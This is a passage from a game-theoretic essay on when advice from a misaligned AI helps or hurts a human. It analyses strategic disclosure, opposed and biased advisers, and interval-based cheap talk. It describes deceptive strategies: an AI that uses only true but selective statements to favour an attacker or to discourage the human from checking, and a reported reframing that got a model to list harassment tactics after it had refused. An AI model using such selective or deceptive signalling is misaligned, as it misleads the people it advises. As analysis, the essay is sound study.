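Theorem 2, which Kazıklı and colleagues credit to Blackwell, covers the opposite extreme, where $u_A = u_H$. The AI's payoff as a function of belief is then $V$, which is convex, so full revelation is optimal. An aligned AI should still reveal everything even if noise sometimes garbles its messages.

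Without commitment, an opposed AI is worth nothing in every equilibrium. An aligned AI can be worth a great deal, but it can also be worth nothing, because babbling is still an equilibrium.

### Payoffs that amount to zero-sum

The result would be of limited interest if it required the two payoffs to cancel exactly. It also holds whenever the AI's payoff has the form

$$u_A(\theta,a) = c(\theta) - \alpha\,u_H(\theta,a), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

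The term $c(\theta)$ depends only on the state, which no message can change, so it doesn't affect which message the AI prefers. Multiplying by a positive $\alpha$ changes the scale of the AI's payoff but not the ranking of its options. The game therefore has the same equilibria as the zero-sum game.

Such payoffs can look quite friendly. Suppose an AI adviser on used cars has these scores:

| Car | AI's score if the human buys | AI's score if the human declines |
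|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | 10 |
| Faulty | 3 | 1 |

The AI's advice is worth nothing here, even though the AI appears to share an interest with the human because it scores 8 when the human buys a sound car and only 3 when the human buys a faulty one. The AI can't make a faulty car sound. It can only influence the human's decision, and for either kind of car it scores 2 points less if the human decides correctly. In this example, $\alpha = 2$ and $c$ is 10 for a sound car and 3 for a faulty one.

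If the AI can't commit, $\alpha$ can even vary from state to state, as long as it stays positive. In each state, the AI picks the message that leaves the human worst off, so the human gets no more than any fixed message would have given. The human's average payoff over the states is therefore at most $V_0$.

With commitment, the size of $\alpha$ in each state starts to matter. Suppose the AI scores 3 when the human buys a faulty car, 1 when the human passes up a sound one, and 0 otherwise. It gains from the wrong decision in both states, but silence gives it only 0.3, from the sound cars that the human passes up. If it labels every sound car and three in seven faulty cars "sound", the human is just willing to buy on that label, and the AI gets 0.9. For two states, Kazıklı and colleagues show that an AI that gains from mistakes in both states reveals nothing only if it gains at least as much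 from the mistake in the less likely state as from the mistake in the likelier one. This AI gains more from the mistake in the likelier state, so it sends information, but the human's payoff is still 0.7.

Paying an opposed AI to be honest can work when $\alpha$ is small and both payoffs are in the same currency. It can't work in the strict zero-sum game, because a payment is one more thing that the human loses and the AI gains. In the coin game, if the AI loses only 0.1 when the human is right and the human promises it 0.2 for every correct guess, the AI gains 0.1 on balance from a correct guess. It is then an equilibrium for the AI to be honest and the human to believe it, and the human nets 0.8 instead of 0.5. The promise has to be binding, and someone has to check the coin afterwards.

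Geffner (2026), in *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments*, studies promises of this kind in sender-receiver games generally. When only the receiver can make them, the receiver can guarantee only the babbling payoff, which equals $V_0$. The 0.8 in the coin game is therefore possible but not guaranteed, because the players could still reach an equilibrium where the human learns nothing.

### Full revelation or nothing

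A committed AI reveals everything when its goals fully align with the human's and nothing when they are fully opposed. There is often a range of outcomes in between, but Theorem 4 of Kazıklı and colleagues identifies a condition under which there is none.

The theorem concerns a human who tries to identify the state and scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the human responds optimally and the AI's resulting expected payoff is a continuous function of the human's belief, then the AI's best policy is either to reveal everything or to reveal nothing, whatever the prior.

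Continuity is a strong requirement. As the human's belief changes gradually, their action changes suddenly when two actions are equally good. The AI's payoff jumps at that point unless the AI is also indifferent between the two actions. For example, the payoff of a seller who scores 1 for every sale isn't continuous, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability that the car is sound reaches 0.5. The saboteur's payoff is continuous, because at 0.5 the human is equally likely to be right with either action.

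So continuity requires the AI to be indifferent wherever the human is. The proof counts how many payoff functions satisfy this. With $M$ states and $M$ possible answers, the AI's payoff function consists of $M^2$ numbers. The indifference conditions reduce to $M^2 - M - 1$ independent linear equations, which leaves $M+1$ degrees of freedom. Payoffs that depend only on the state account for $M$ of these, and the human's own payoff function accounts for the last one. Every solution therefore has the form

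$$u_A(\theta,a) = c(\theta) + \alpha\,u_H(\theta,a)$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the game is equivalent to the fully aligned one and the AI reveals everything. If $\alpha$ is negative, it is equivalent to the zero-sum game and the AI reveals nothing. At $\alpha = 0$, the AI is indifferent to what the human does. The outcome is all-or-nothing because continuity rules out any partial conflict.

Kazıklı and colleagues note that the theorem extends to other human payoffs, provided that some belief gives every state a positive probability and makes the human indifferent between all actions. Without that condition, continuity isn't enough. The earlier example with two bets and a safe option has no such belief, since the human switches from betting on state 1 to the safe option when the probability of state 2 reaches 1/3, and from the safe option to betting on state 2 when it reaches 4/5. Suppose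 the AI scores 0 when the human bets on state 1 and 7 when the human bets on state 2. When the human plays safe, the AI scores −5 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. The AI is then indifferent at both switching points, so its payoff is continuous.

With a prior of 1/2, the AI gets 2.5 by revealing nothing and 3.5 by revealing everything. It can get 4.375 by revealing state 1 only three-quarters of the time it occurs and sending the state 2 message the rest of the time. This also helps the human, who gets 2.375 instead of the 2 available without advice.

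### Do populations settle where messages mean nothing?

An equilibrium describes what happens once both sides have worked out their best responses, but it doesn't explain how they get there. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) replaces reasoning with imitation in the coin game.

In their model, $N$ senders and $N$ receivers have fixed roles. Each sender either lies or tells the truth, and each receiver either believes or disbelieves. A sender gets $b_s$ if the receiver guesses wrong and $-c_s$ if the receiver guesses right. A receiver gets $b_r$ for a right guess and $-c_r$ for a wrong one. These payoffs have the form given above, with $\alpha = (b_s+c_s)/(b_r+c_r)$, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. Players compare themselves with others in the same role and copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

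Let $x$ be the share of liars among senders and $y$ the share of believers among receivers. In an infinitely large population, they change according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} \propto (b_s+c_s)\,x(1-x)(2y-1), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} \propto -(b_r+c_r)\,y(1-y)(2x-1)$$

The share of liars among senders grows while most receivers are believers, and the share of believers among receivers shrinks while most senders are liars. If both shares are one half ($x = y = 1/2$), messages carry no information and the shares stay constant. Otherwise, the population circles that point forever on a closed orbit set by its starting position. If both sides have equal stakes and both shares start at 0.6, each keeps swinging between 0.36 and 0.64.

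The theorem still holds on average. The share of correct guesses at any moment is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12(2x-1)(2y-1)$, and the two equations imply that the last term averages to zero over each orbit. Receivers do slightly better than chance at some times and slightly worse at others, but they are right half the time over a full cycle.

In finite populations, however, chance fluctuations push the population off the orbit until every sender uses one strategy and every receiver uses one strategy. Vieira and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each setting to estimate how often each of the four possible end states occurs. Receivers are always right in two of these states, where liars face disbelievers or truth-tellers face believers, and always wrong in the other two.

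The role with more at stake usually loses. Its payoff differences are larger, so its members copy each other faster and usually settle on a single strategy first. The other role then adapts to that strategy and wins every round. If the senders have more at stake, for example, they may all become liars, and the receivers then learn to disbelieve them. As the population grows, the probability that the slower role wins approaches 1. With equal stakes and an even start, all four end states are equally likely, so receivers are again right half the time on average.

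These end states don't contradict the theorem, because none of them is an equilibrium. Once every sender lies and every receiver disbelieves, a single truthful sender would do better than the rest. But there is no truthful sender left to imitate, and the model has no experimentation, so the population stays stuck. An AI that occasionally tried something new would escape, and the cycle would presumably start again. Receivers who only imitate can also finish below $V_0$, which can't happen to a human who knows the sending rule and responds optimally.

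### Misaligned but not opposed

Strict opposition is a demanding condition, and occasional lying is poor evidence for it. The AI in the previous section's betting game sometimes lies, yet the human gains a great deal from its advice because the AI usually benefits when the human wins. An opposed AI in the coin game still tells the truth half the time. Counting an AI's false statements doesn't show whether a game is zero-sum, because that depends on what the AI gains from the human's mistakes. The theorem also doesn't cover cases where the human's opponent is a third party rather than the AI.

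Ward and colleagues give an example where the same AI is valuable or worthless depending on the prior. A human commander wants to launch a nuclear strike only if an enemy attack is coming. The AI never wants a launch. It decides whether the commander sees an intelligence report on the enemy's plans, but it can't read the report itself. The commander scores 1 for the right decision and −1 for the wrong one.

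If the probability of an attack is 0.6, a commander without the report launches and expects a payoff of 0.2. The AI releases the report because that is the only way to prevent some of the launches, and the commander's payoff rises to 1. If the probability is 0.4, a commander without the report holds fire and again expects 0.2. The AI prefers that outcome, so it withholds the report and the commander gains nothing. The two sides disagree only when an attack is coming, so the game isn't zero-sum at either probability.

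Partly shared interests don't guarantee a gain, as the second prior shows. The seller who can't commit is another example, since its advice is worth nothing even though both sides would profit from the sale of a sound car. In another example from Ward and colleagues, there is no conflict, because the AI gains nothing if the human answers wrongly. The human has to say whether a diamond is in a vault, and both possibilities are equally likely. The AI tracks the diamond but is rewarded for precision, so it reports exact coordinates that the human can't interpret. The human is right only half the time, the same as without the AI.

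## The case that AI advice can leave the human worse off

The proof that a human can't lose by listening assumes that nobody else reacts to the AI and that the human's other information stays the same. If either assumption fails, advice can lower the human's payoff even when the AI is honest and its goal is to help.

### Advice that a rival can read

Mattsson and colleagues add an attacker whose interests conflict with the human's. In their simplest game, a treasure lies at one of two locations with equal probability, and the human and the attacker each search one of them. If exactly one player searches the right location, that player scores 1 and the other scores 0. Otherwise each scores 1/2. The payoffs add up to 1, so subtracting 1/2 from each makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's choices.

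Without advice, both players guess and the human expects a score of 1/2. If an AI privately tells the human where the treasure is, the human always searches the right place. The attacker also finds it half the time, so the human scores 1/2 or 1 with equal probability and expects 3/4. If the attacker can read the advice too, both go straight to the treasure and the human again expects 1/2. A vaguer public message wouldn't help either, because any public message leaves both players with the same beliefs and options, so neither has an advantage.

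A chatbot that can't tell who is asking in effect gives public advice. When Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When they claimed to expect this behaviour from a coworker and asked what to look out for, it listed tactics. Someone planning to upset a coworker could send the second prompt as easily as a worried employee could.

The same problem arises when the AI's advantage is computing power. Mattsson and colleagues prove that in typical zero-sum games, anyone who has the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's with relatively little computation. So if public advice always lets the defender find their best strategy, an attacker with at least as much computing power can use it to find their own.

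Public advice has no value in the treasure game, but in other games its value depends on what the AI leaves out. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely states, in which the human and the attacker each choose between two actions. Only the human's choice matters in states A and B, and only the attacker's choice matters in states C and D. The player whose choice matters wins if they know the state. With no advice, or with full public disclosure, the human wins half the time. If the AI announces A or B when it occurs but sends the same message in C and D, the human wins 3/4 of the time.

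An AI that sided with the attacker could do the reverse, announcing C and D but sending the same message for A and B. The human would then win only 1/4 of the time, less often than with no AI. This AI never makes a false statement, and the human understands its rule perfectly. The no-harm proof doesn't apply, because the attacker reacts to the messages.

### A private helper that provokes a worse attack

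In the next game, the attacker never sees the advice, and the AI has the same payoffs as the human. There are two equally likely states. The human can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker simultaneously chooses L or R. Each cell gives the human's payoff, then the attacker's.

| Human's action | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Guess correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Decline to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
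| Guess incorrectly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, a guess is right half the time, so it gives the human an average of −4 against L and −3 against R. Declining gives 1 against L and 3 against R, so the human declines whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and plays R, getting 1 instead of 0, and the human gets 3.

Now suppose that an AI sees the state and can reveal it privately to the human. A correct guess gives the human 1 more than declining against either move, so the AI reveals the state and the human guesses correctly. The attacker knows that the AI exists and expects a correct guess. Against a correct guess, L gives the attacker 1 and R gives 0, so the attacker plays L and the human gets 2. Neither the AI nor the human can improve on this, because declining against L would give the human only 1. The information raises the human's payoff by 1, but the attacker's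 switch from R to L lowers it by 2.

The human can't avoid the harm by planning to ignore the advice, because the attacker can't see whether the human ignores it. If the attacker expected the human to ignore the advice and played R, the human would use it after all and get 4 instead of 3.

The result depends on the human believing the AI. Mattsson and colleagues don't say whether the private signal is verifiable. If the signal is cheap talk, there is also a babbling equilibrium in which the human ignores the AI, declines to guess and gets a payoff of 3. If the AI can prove the state, that equilibrium disappears.

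Deception can make this loss worse or remove it. Suppose there is a small, known probability that the AI wants the human to guess incorrectly. If that probability is 5 per cent, following the advice is still better than declining whichever move the attacker plays, so the human follows it and the attacker plays L. The human's payoff is then $0.95 \times 2 - 0.05 \times 10 = 1.4$. At 10 per cent, following is worse than declining whichever move the attacker plays, so the human declines and the attacker returns to R. The human then gets 3 again, which is more than with a perfectly honest AI.

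### Why the helper does no harm in a zero-sum game

This loss can't occur in a two-player zero-sum game, where the human's equilibrium payoff is the most that the human can guarantee whatever the attacker does. After receiving private advice, the human can still ignore it and play the strategy that guaranteed this payoff without the AI. The guarantee still holds, even if the attacker knows about the AI, because the attacker has learned nothing about the state and has the same moves as before.

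Without the AI, the human in the guessing game can guarantee a payoff of only 1, by declining, but gets 3 because the attacker prefers R. The AI raises the payoff the human can guarantee from 1 to 2, but lowers the payoff the human gets from 3 to 2. In a zero-sum game, the guaranteed and actual payoffs are always equal.

*Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* states that knowing more never hurts a player in these games. Peski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, gives exact conditions for ranking what the players know, based on adding noise to each player's information. Because the players' interests are opposed, better information for the attacker can't help the human. Public advice improves both players' information, which is why it could raise the human's chance of winning to 3/4 or lower it to 1/4 in the four-state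 game.

Outside zero-sum games, having more information can leave a player worse off. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues prove in *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) that in almost any game, information can have negative value for a player unless there are limits on how the game's parameters may change. In one of their examples, the player who moves second is worse off for seeing the first player's move, because the first player knows that the second will see it and adapt, and can take advantage of this. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) contains an example, also outside the zero-sum case, in which giving more information to two opposing teams leaves every member of both teams worse off.

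### When silence gives the human away

Mattsson and colleagues describe a second game in which a helpful AI does harm, this time with public messages. The human is strong or weak with equal probability, and at first neither the human nor the attacker knows which. The AI sees the human's type and can prove it publicly or stay silent, but it can't prove anything false. The attacker then chooses how hard to attack. The human's payoff is again listed first.

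| Human's type | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from no attack. It chooses the minor attack, and the human gets a payoff of 2.

An AI that wants to help would prefer to stay silent about a weak human. But if the AI proves that a human is strong, the attacker's best response is not to attack, which gives the human a payoff of 3 instead of 2. The AI therefore discloses strength whenever it can. The attacker knows this, so it treats silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack.

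The AI can't avoid this outcome. Staying silent about a strong human would bring a major attack and lower the human's payoff from 3 to 0. Disclosing a weak human's type would bring the same major attack as silence. The human gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, for an average of −3.5. In this game, the AI's ability to tell the truth lowers the human's average payoff by 5.5.

The ability to lie would remove the loss. If the AI could also claim that a weak human was strong, it would do so every time. It would be lying about half of all humans, but nobody would be misled, because the attacker would know this and learn nothing from the claim. The attacker would return to the minor attack, and the human's payoff would return to 2.

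### Committing to silence

In both of these games, an AI that could commit in advance to saying nothing would remove the harm. The attacker would then have no reason to act differently than it does without an AI, so the human would get 3 in the guessing game and 2 in the game with strong and weak types.

An AI's mere intention to stay silent isn't credible, because the attacker anticipates that the AI will break its silence to help the human. In the guessing game, an AI that expected the attacker to play R could raise the human's payoff from 3 to 4 by revealing the state. In the other game, it could raise a strong human's payoff from 2 to 3.

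In the used-car example, the ability to commit helped only the seller. Here it helps the human, because the AI and the human share a goal and the attacker is the one who responds to the messages.

In the second game, the AI can leave the human better off than either silence or honesty would by committing to a misinformation policy aimed at the attacker. Suppose it announces "strong" for 80 per cent of strong humans and 40 per cent of weak ones, and "weak" for the rest. After "strong", the attacker believes that the human is strong with probability 2/3, and is just willing not to attack. After "weak", the probability is 1/4, and the attacker is just willing to settle for a minor attack. The AI announces "strong" 60 per cent of the time, so the human's average payoff is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 2 = 2.6$.

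### Advice that stops the human from checking

People often read advice before deciding how much to investigate for themselves, so the advice can change what other information the human has, even when there is no rival. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the human reads an AI's message, chooses how much more information to buy and then acts. The gross value is the expected payoff from that action, and the net value subtracts what the human spent on investigating.

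One of their examples has three states, two risky actions and a safe one.

| State | Action 1 | Safe action | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | −12 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −12 | 3 | 6 |

The prior probabilities are about 0.20 for state 1, 0.09 for state 2 and 0.70 for state 3. Without the AI, the human's best plan is to investigate carefully and then choose between the two risky actions, never the safe one. This plan has a gross value of 5.36.

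The AI sends one of two equally likely messages. One raises the probability of state 3 to 0.94, and the human takes action 3 about 99 per cent of the time, with little further checking. The other lowers it to 0.46, and the human takes the safe action about 91 per cent of the time. The gross value falls by 17.6 per cent, to 4.42.

The messages are useful on their own. A human who could not investigate would take the safe action without them, for a payoff of 3, and would get 4.22 on average with them. The loss arises because the messages replace an investigation that was worth more. An AI that fully revealed the state would raise the gross value to 5.72, so the quality of decisions first falls and then rises as the AI becomes more informative.

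In this example, the loss disappears once the saved effort is counted. The human's decisions get worse by 0.94, but the human saves 1.53 in investigation effort, so the net value rises by 0.59. Chen and colleagues prove that no AI signal can lower the net value if the effort of investigating is proportional to the expected reduction in Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Under that condition, advice never increases the average effort a given investigation takes. The human could still carry out the original investigation, and skips it only when the saved effort is worth more than the lost accuracy.

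Net value is the right measure of whether the AI helps a human who both does the investigating and lives with the result. Gross value matters to anyone who depends on the decision without sharing that work. If a doctor orders fewer tests because of an AI's advice, the doctor saves effort while the patient bears the loss in accuracy. An employer who judges only the final decisions would also see them get worse.

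Chen and colleagues also give an example in which the net value falls. A doctor decides whether to treat a patient whose condition is one of three types. The AI sends one of two equally likely messages, and the effort of investigating depends on a different measure of uncertainty, the Gini index. The advice lowers the gross value from 1.11 to 0.86 and the net value from 0.63 to 0.50, so the doctor is worse off even after counting the saved effort.

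Ignoring the message and investigating as before would not restore the doctor's original payoff, because in this model the cost of an investigation depends on what the doctor believes at the start, and the advice changes those beliefs. The investigation that was best without the AI costs 0.48 at the prior, but the same investigation would cost 0.66 on average after the doctor reads the advice.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether real costs behave the same way. A laboratory usually charges the same for a blood test whatever the doctor suspects. If every test has a fixed price, the doctor can read the advice and still order the original tests at the same price, so the net value can't fall. The gross loss is the more robust result because it requires only that the human reasonably decides a check is no longer worth the effort.

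Chen and colleagues take the AI's signal as given, so their results don't depend on the AI's goals. An AI with the goal of causing bad decisions could use only true statements and still choose the signal that discouraged the human from making the most valuable checks. If the human knew the AI's rule for sending signals and faced entropy-based costs, the human's net value still couldn't fall, but people relying on the human's decision could end up worse off.

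### Advisers who adjust to the AI

The human's other information may come from people, who can change what they say once the human has an AI. Suppose a used car is sound, repairable or a wreck, each with probability 1/3. A dealer knows which it is and can say "sound" or "faulty". The human can then buy the car as it is, buy it and pay the dealer for repairs, or walk away. The table lists the human's payoff first, then the dealer's.

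| Car | Buy as it is | Buy with repairs | Walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Repairable | −4, 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Wreck | −4, 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Without an AI, the game has an equilibrium in which the dealer is honest. A human who hears "faulty" doesn't know which kind of fault the car has, and buying with repairs is the best response on average. The dealer prefers this outcome because he earns more from repairing a faulty car than from passing it off as sound. The human's average payoff is 2.

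Now an honest AI tells the human whether the car is repairable, and the dealer knows this. If the car is repairable, the human buys it with repairs and gets 3. If it isn't, it is either sound or a wreck, and the dealer no longer has a reason to admit that a wreck is faulty, because the human would then refuse to buy it. The dealer therefore calls every such car "sound", so the human can't tell the sound cars from the wrecks and can't expect more than 0. The human's average payoff drops from 2 to 1.

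The AI's information is accurate and would help a human who had no dealer to ask, raising the average payoff from 2/3 to 1. It does harm here because it destroys the dealer's reason to be honest. (If the human had never believed the dealer in the first place, the AI would help in the same way.)

*Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) has a related example in which an art buyer is better off without expert knowledge of art. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) proves more generally that learning something before the sender speaks can hurt the receiver. This can happen in what the paper calls a simple game, with only three states, three actions and two messages.

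*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an adviser who doesn't know whether the human will consult an AI. The human estimates a number by averaging a prior estimate with the available recommendations, weighting each by how much they trust it. The adviser can predict the AI's recommendation, for instance by asking the same chatbot, and wants the human's final estimate to be as close as possible to a target $r$.

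Suppose the target and the human's prior estimate are both 100, and the AI says 80. The human weights the adviser's recommendation and the prior estimate equally, and weights the AI's number twice as heavily as either. If the human consults the AI half the time, the adviser's best recommendation is 108.

| Situation | Adviser's number | Estimate without consulting the AI | Estimate after consulting the AI | Adviser's average squared loss |
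|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human never consults the AI | 100 | 100 | n/a | 0 |
| Half the time; adviser doesn't adjust | 100 | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Half the time; adviser adjusts | 108 | 104 | 92 | 40 |
| The human always consults the AI | 140 | n/a | 100 | 0 |

If the adviser knows for certain whether the human will consult the AI, it can cancel out the AI's influence completely. Otherwise a single recommendation has to serve both cases and suits neither. With $\pi$ for the probability that the human consults the AI, $t$ for the weight on the AI relative to the combined weight on the adviser and the prior estimate, and $s$ for the AI's number, the adviser's smallest possible loss is

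$$\frac{\pi(1-\pi)\,t^2}{(1-\pi)(1+t)^2+\pi}\,(r-s)^2$$

This is the adviser's loss, measured against the adviser's target. It equals the human's squared error only if the target is the truth, so the human can end up better or worse off when the adviser loses. If the true number in the example is 100, the AI leaves the human worse off on average, and also when the human doesn't consult it, because the adviser now says 108 instead of 100. If the true number is 80 and the adviser is pushing the human towards 100, the human's average squared error falls from 400 to 360 when the human consults the AI half the time.

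Two assumptions of the no-harm proof fail in this model. The adviser's recommendation changes because of the AI, and the human doesn't allow for the change. Liu and Sinchaisri assume the human treats the recommendation as an honest but noisy measurement. A human who knew the adviser's formula and had seen the AI's number could calculate the target exactly from the recommendation, and would lose nothing if the target was the truth.

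A deceptive AI could do more damage by moving its number further from the truth. For an adviser whose target is the truth, the loss grows with the square of the gap, so an AI that said 60 instead of 80 would raise the loss from 40 to 160. The adviser's 108 is itself false when the true number is 100, but it doesn't count as deception here because the adviser says it to bring the human's estimate closer to the truth on average.

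Liu and Sinchaisri tested a simpler form of counteraction with 69 participants in an online forecasting game. Participants saw one recommendation from a "personal AI" and another from an "enterprise AI", which played the part of the adviser. Both recommendations were numbers the researchers had prepared in advance. In some rounds, the two numbers were equally far from the correct answer in opposite directions, so averaging them would have given a perfect forecast.

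Participants' average error was 24.9 with counteraction and 30.3 without it. After averaging within each participant, error was 5.5 lower with counteraction, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the experiment doesn't settle whether counteraction helped. In earlier rounds with both recommendations on screen, participants put about 35 per cent of the weight on their own initial forecast, which helps to explain why the two errors didn't cancel out. The personal AI was available in every round of this comparison, so the result concerns only the adviser's policy and doesn't show whether participants would have done better without the AI.

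## How far the interests of the AI and the human must overlap

A shopping assistant that earns a commission wants its user to find a suitable product, but also to spend a little more than the user would like, so its goals only partly overlap with the user's. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an adviser like this can communicate when its messages affect both parties only through the user's response and it can't commit to a policy.

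Their model covers many payoff functions. In the example that later papers use most, the state $\omega$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the human chooses a number $a$. The human's payoff is $-(a-\omega)^2$ and the AI's is $-(a-\omega-b)^2$, as in *Truthful AI Advisors*. The bias $b$ measures how far apart their interests are. Suppose $\omega$ is the share of a budget that a repair requires. The human wants to spend exactly that share, and the AI wants the human to spend $b$ more.

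The human's loss is the squared error. Without the AI, the human's best choice is 1/2, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083.

### Why full honesty unravels

If the AI named the exact share and the human believed it, the AI would gain by naming $\omega+b$ instead, because the human would then spend the AI's preferred amount. A human who expected this would subtract $b$, and the AI would then do better by naming $\omega+2b$. The same thing would happen with any discount the human applied, because the AI can name a larger number as easily as a smaller one.

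The conflict also limits how finely the AI can communicate. Suppose that its messages can lead the human to choose either $a$ or a larger number $a'$. The AI prefers whichever is closer to $\omega+b$, so it steers the human to $a$ only in states up to the point $t$ where $t+b$ lies halfway between the two. With squared-error losses, a rational human who reads a message chooses the average of the states in which the AI sends it, so $a$ can't exceed $t$:

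$$a \;\le\; t = \frac{a+a'}{2}-b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a'-a \;\ge\; 2b$$

Any two choices the AI can induce are at least $2b$ apart, so only finitely many fit between 0 and 1. The AI therefore can't convey the exact state, however small its bias.

### Intervals instead of numbers

The AI wants the human to choose a higher number when the state is higher, so the states in which it prefers any one choice form an interval. The human learns from the AI's message only which interval contains the state, and then chooses the midpoint of that interval.

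Let $t_j$ be the boundary between interval $j$ and the next one up. The AI must be indifferent between the two midpoints there, or it would send the other message in some states near the boundary:

$$t_j+b=\frac12\left(\frac{t_{j-1}+t_j}{2}+\frac{t_j+t_{j+1}}{2}\right)$$

Rearranging gives $t_{j+1}-t_j=(t_j-t_{j-1})+4b$, so each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. The AI wants the human to overestimate the state, so low reports are easier to believe and the AI can be more precise about low states.

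The lengths of $N$ intervals must add up to 1, which makes the first one $1/N-2b(N-1)$ long. This is positive only if $2bN(N-1)<1$. Two intervals therefore require a bias below 1/4, three below 1/12, and four below 1/24.

When $b=0.1$, two intervals fit, with lengths 0.3 and 0.7. The human spends 0.15 after the lower message and 0.65 after the higher one. At the boundary of 0.3, the AI wants the human to spend 0.4, which is 0.25 from both amounts.

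An interval of length $\ell$ occurs with probability $\ell$ and leaves an average squared error of $\ell^2/12$. Adding these up over $N$ intervals gives the human's expected loss:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\ell_j^3}{12}=\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$$

With $b=0.1$ and two intervals, the human's expected loss is about 0.031, compared with 0.083 without advice. The table gives the lowest equilibrium loss at each bias. The last column compares the human's gain with the gain an honest AI would provide.

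| Bias | Most intervals possible | Human's expected loss | Share of an honest AI's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

As the bias approaches 1/4, the lower interval shrinks to nothing and the gain falls smoothly to zero. At 1/4 or above, the AI's advice conveys no information, even though the AI and the human both want higher spending when the repair needs more. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that, under some further assumptions, the human's payoff in the most informative equilibrium rises as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

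The cutoff depends on how much the human already knows. If the human has narrowed the state to a range of length $L$, and every value in it is equally likely, the cutoff becomes $L/4$. An AI with a bias of 0.1 is therefore useless to a human who has narrowed the range to 0.4 or less.

The cutoff also depends on the prior. Bertomeu and Cheynel cite a proof that if the state follows a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, an equilibrium exists for any number of intervals. Even an AI with a bias of one standard deviation can credibly warn of an extremely low state. In the equilibrium with two messages, it sends this warning about 1 per cent of the time, which reduces the human's expected loss by about 7 per cent. With a uniform prior, a bias of one standard deviation (0.289) is past the cutoff.

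### Which equilibrium to expect

The table shows the human's lowest expected loss in any equilibrium. Whenever an equilibrium with $N$ intervals exists, so does one with each smaller number, down to the babbling equilibrium, which has one interval. With a bias of 0.01, the expected loss can be as low as 0.003 or as high as 0.083, depending on the equilibrium, so the human may gain a great deal from the AI or nothing.

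Before the AI sees the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. The human's choices are right on average, so the AI's expected loss is the human's plus $b^2$. With a bias of $b = 0.1$, the AI's expected loss is 0.041 with two intervals and 0.093 with babbling, but would be only 0.01 if the human always knew the state. As Sobel notes, both sides are therefore worse off when the AI can lie than they would be under complete honesty.

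This agreement may no longer hold once the AI has seen the state. In state 0.3, for example, the AI wants the human to spend 0.4. Babbling would lead the human to spend 0.5, which is closer to 0.4 than either 0.15 or 0.65 is.

There is still some reason to expect a better outcome than babbling, where the human ignores all messages and spends 0.5. In state 0, an AI with a bias of 0.1 wants the human to spend 0.1, so it would rather reveal the state and have the human spend nothing than let the human spend 0.5. If the human would believe an unexpected claim that the state is 0, the AI would make that claim, and the babbling equilibrium would break down. In the equilibrium with two intervals, the AI in state 0 already gets the human to spend 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than spending nothing would be, so it has no reason to make the claim.

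A small payoff penalty for lying has a similar effect. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) cites an analysis of equilibria in which a higher state never leads to a lower message, and a higher message never leads to a lower choice. As the penalty shrinks to zero, these equilibria can approach only the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium, given a standard condition on payoffs. Neither argument rules out babbling when there is no penalty for lying.

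### Vague, dishonest or deceptive

Sobel shows that an AI that communicates in intervals can produce the same outcome with truthful messages or with lies. With a bias of 0.1, the AI could truthfully say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". It could instead say "0.99" for the lower interval and "1" for the higher one, which would almost always be a lie, though a human who knew the code would learn just as much. Sobel cites a result that favours the exaggerated version. If messages have a natural order and both sides rule out strategies that are never better than some alternative, only the highest messages remain in use.

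Whether the truthful version is deceptive depends on how the human would interpret messages that the AI never sends. If the human would interpret any other message as one of the usual two, the AI cannot convey the state more accurately, so it isn't deceptive by Sobel's definition. But if the human would believe the claim "exactly 0", saying "below 0.3" in state 0 is deceptive. The human's expected loss is 0.031 in both cases.

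A true statement can also do more damage than a false one. In state 0.35, the AI truthfully says "above 0.3", and the human spends 0.65, 0.30 too much. If the AI had falsely said "below 0.3", the human would have spent 0.15, 0.20 too little. Ignoring the AI would still be worse on average, with an expected loss of 0.083. Sobel concludes that allowing damaging messages can benefit the receiver, because the alternative is babbling.

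The same reasoning applies to lies. Sobel describes an equilibrium with two states and two messages in which the sender always tells the truth in one state and sometimes lies in the other. He doesn't specify the payoffs, but we can take them from a version of the used-car example. The car is again sound with probability 0.3, and the human can now pay for an inspection before deciding. The table lists the human's payoff first, then the AI's.

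| Car | Buy outright | Inspect first | Decline |
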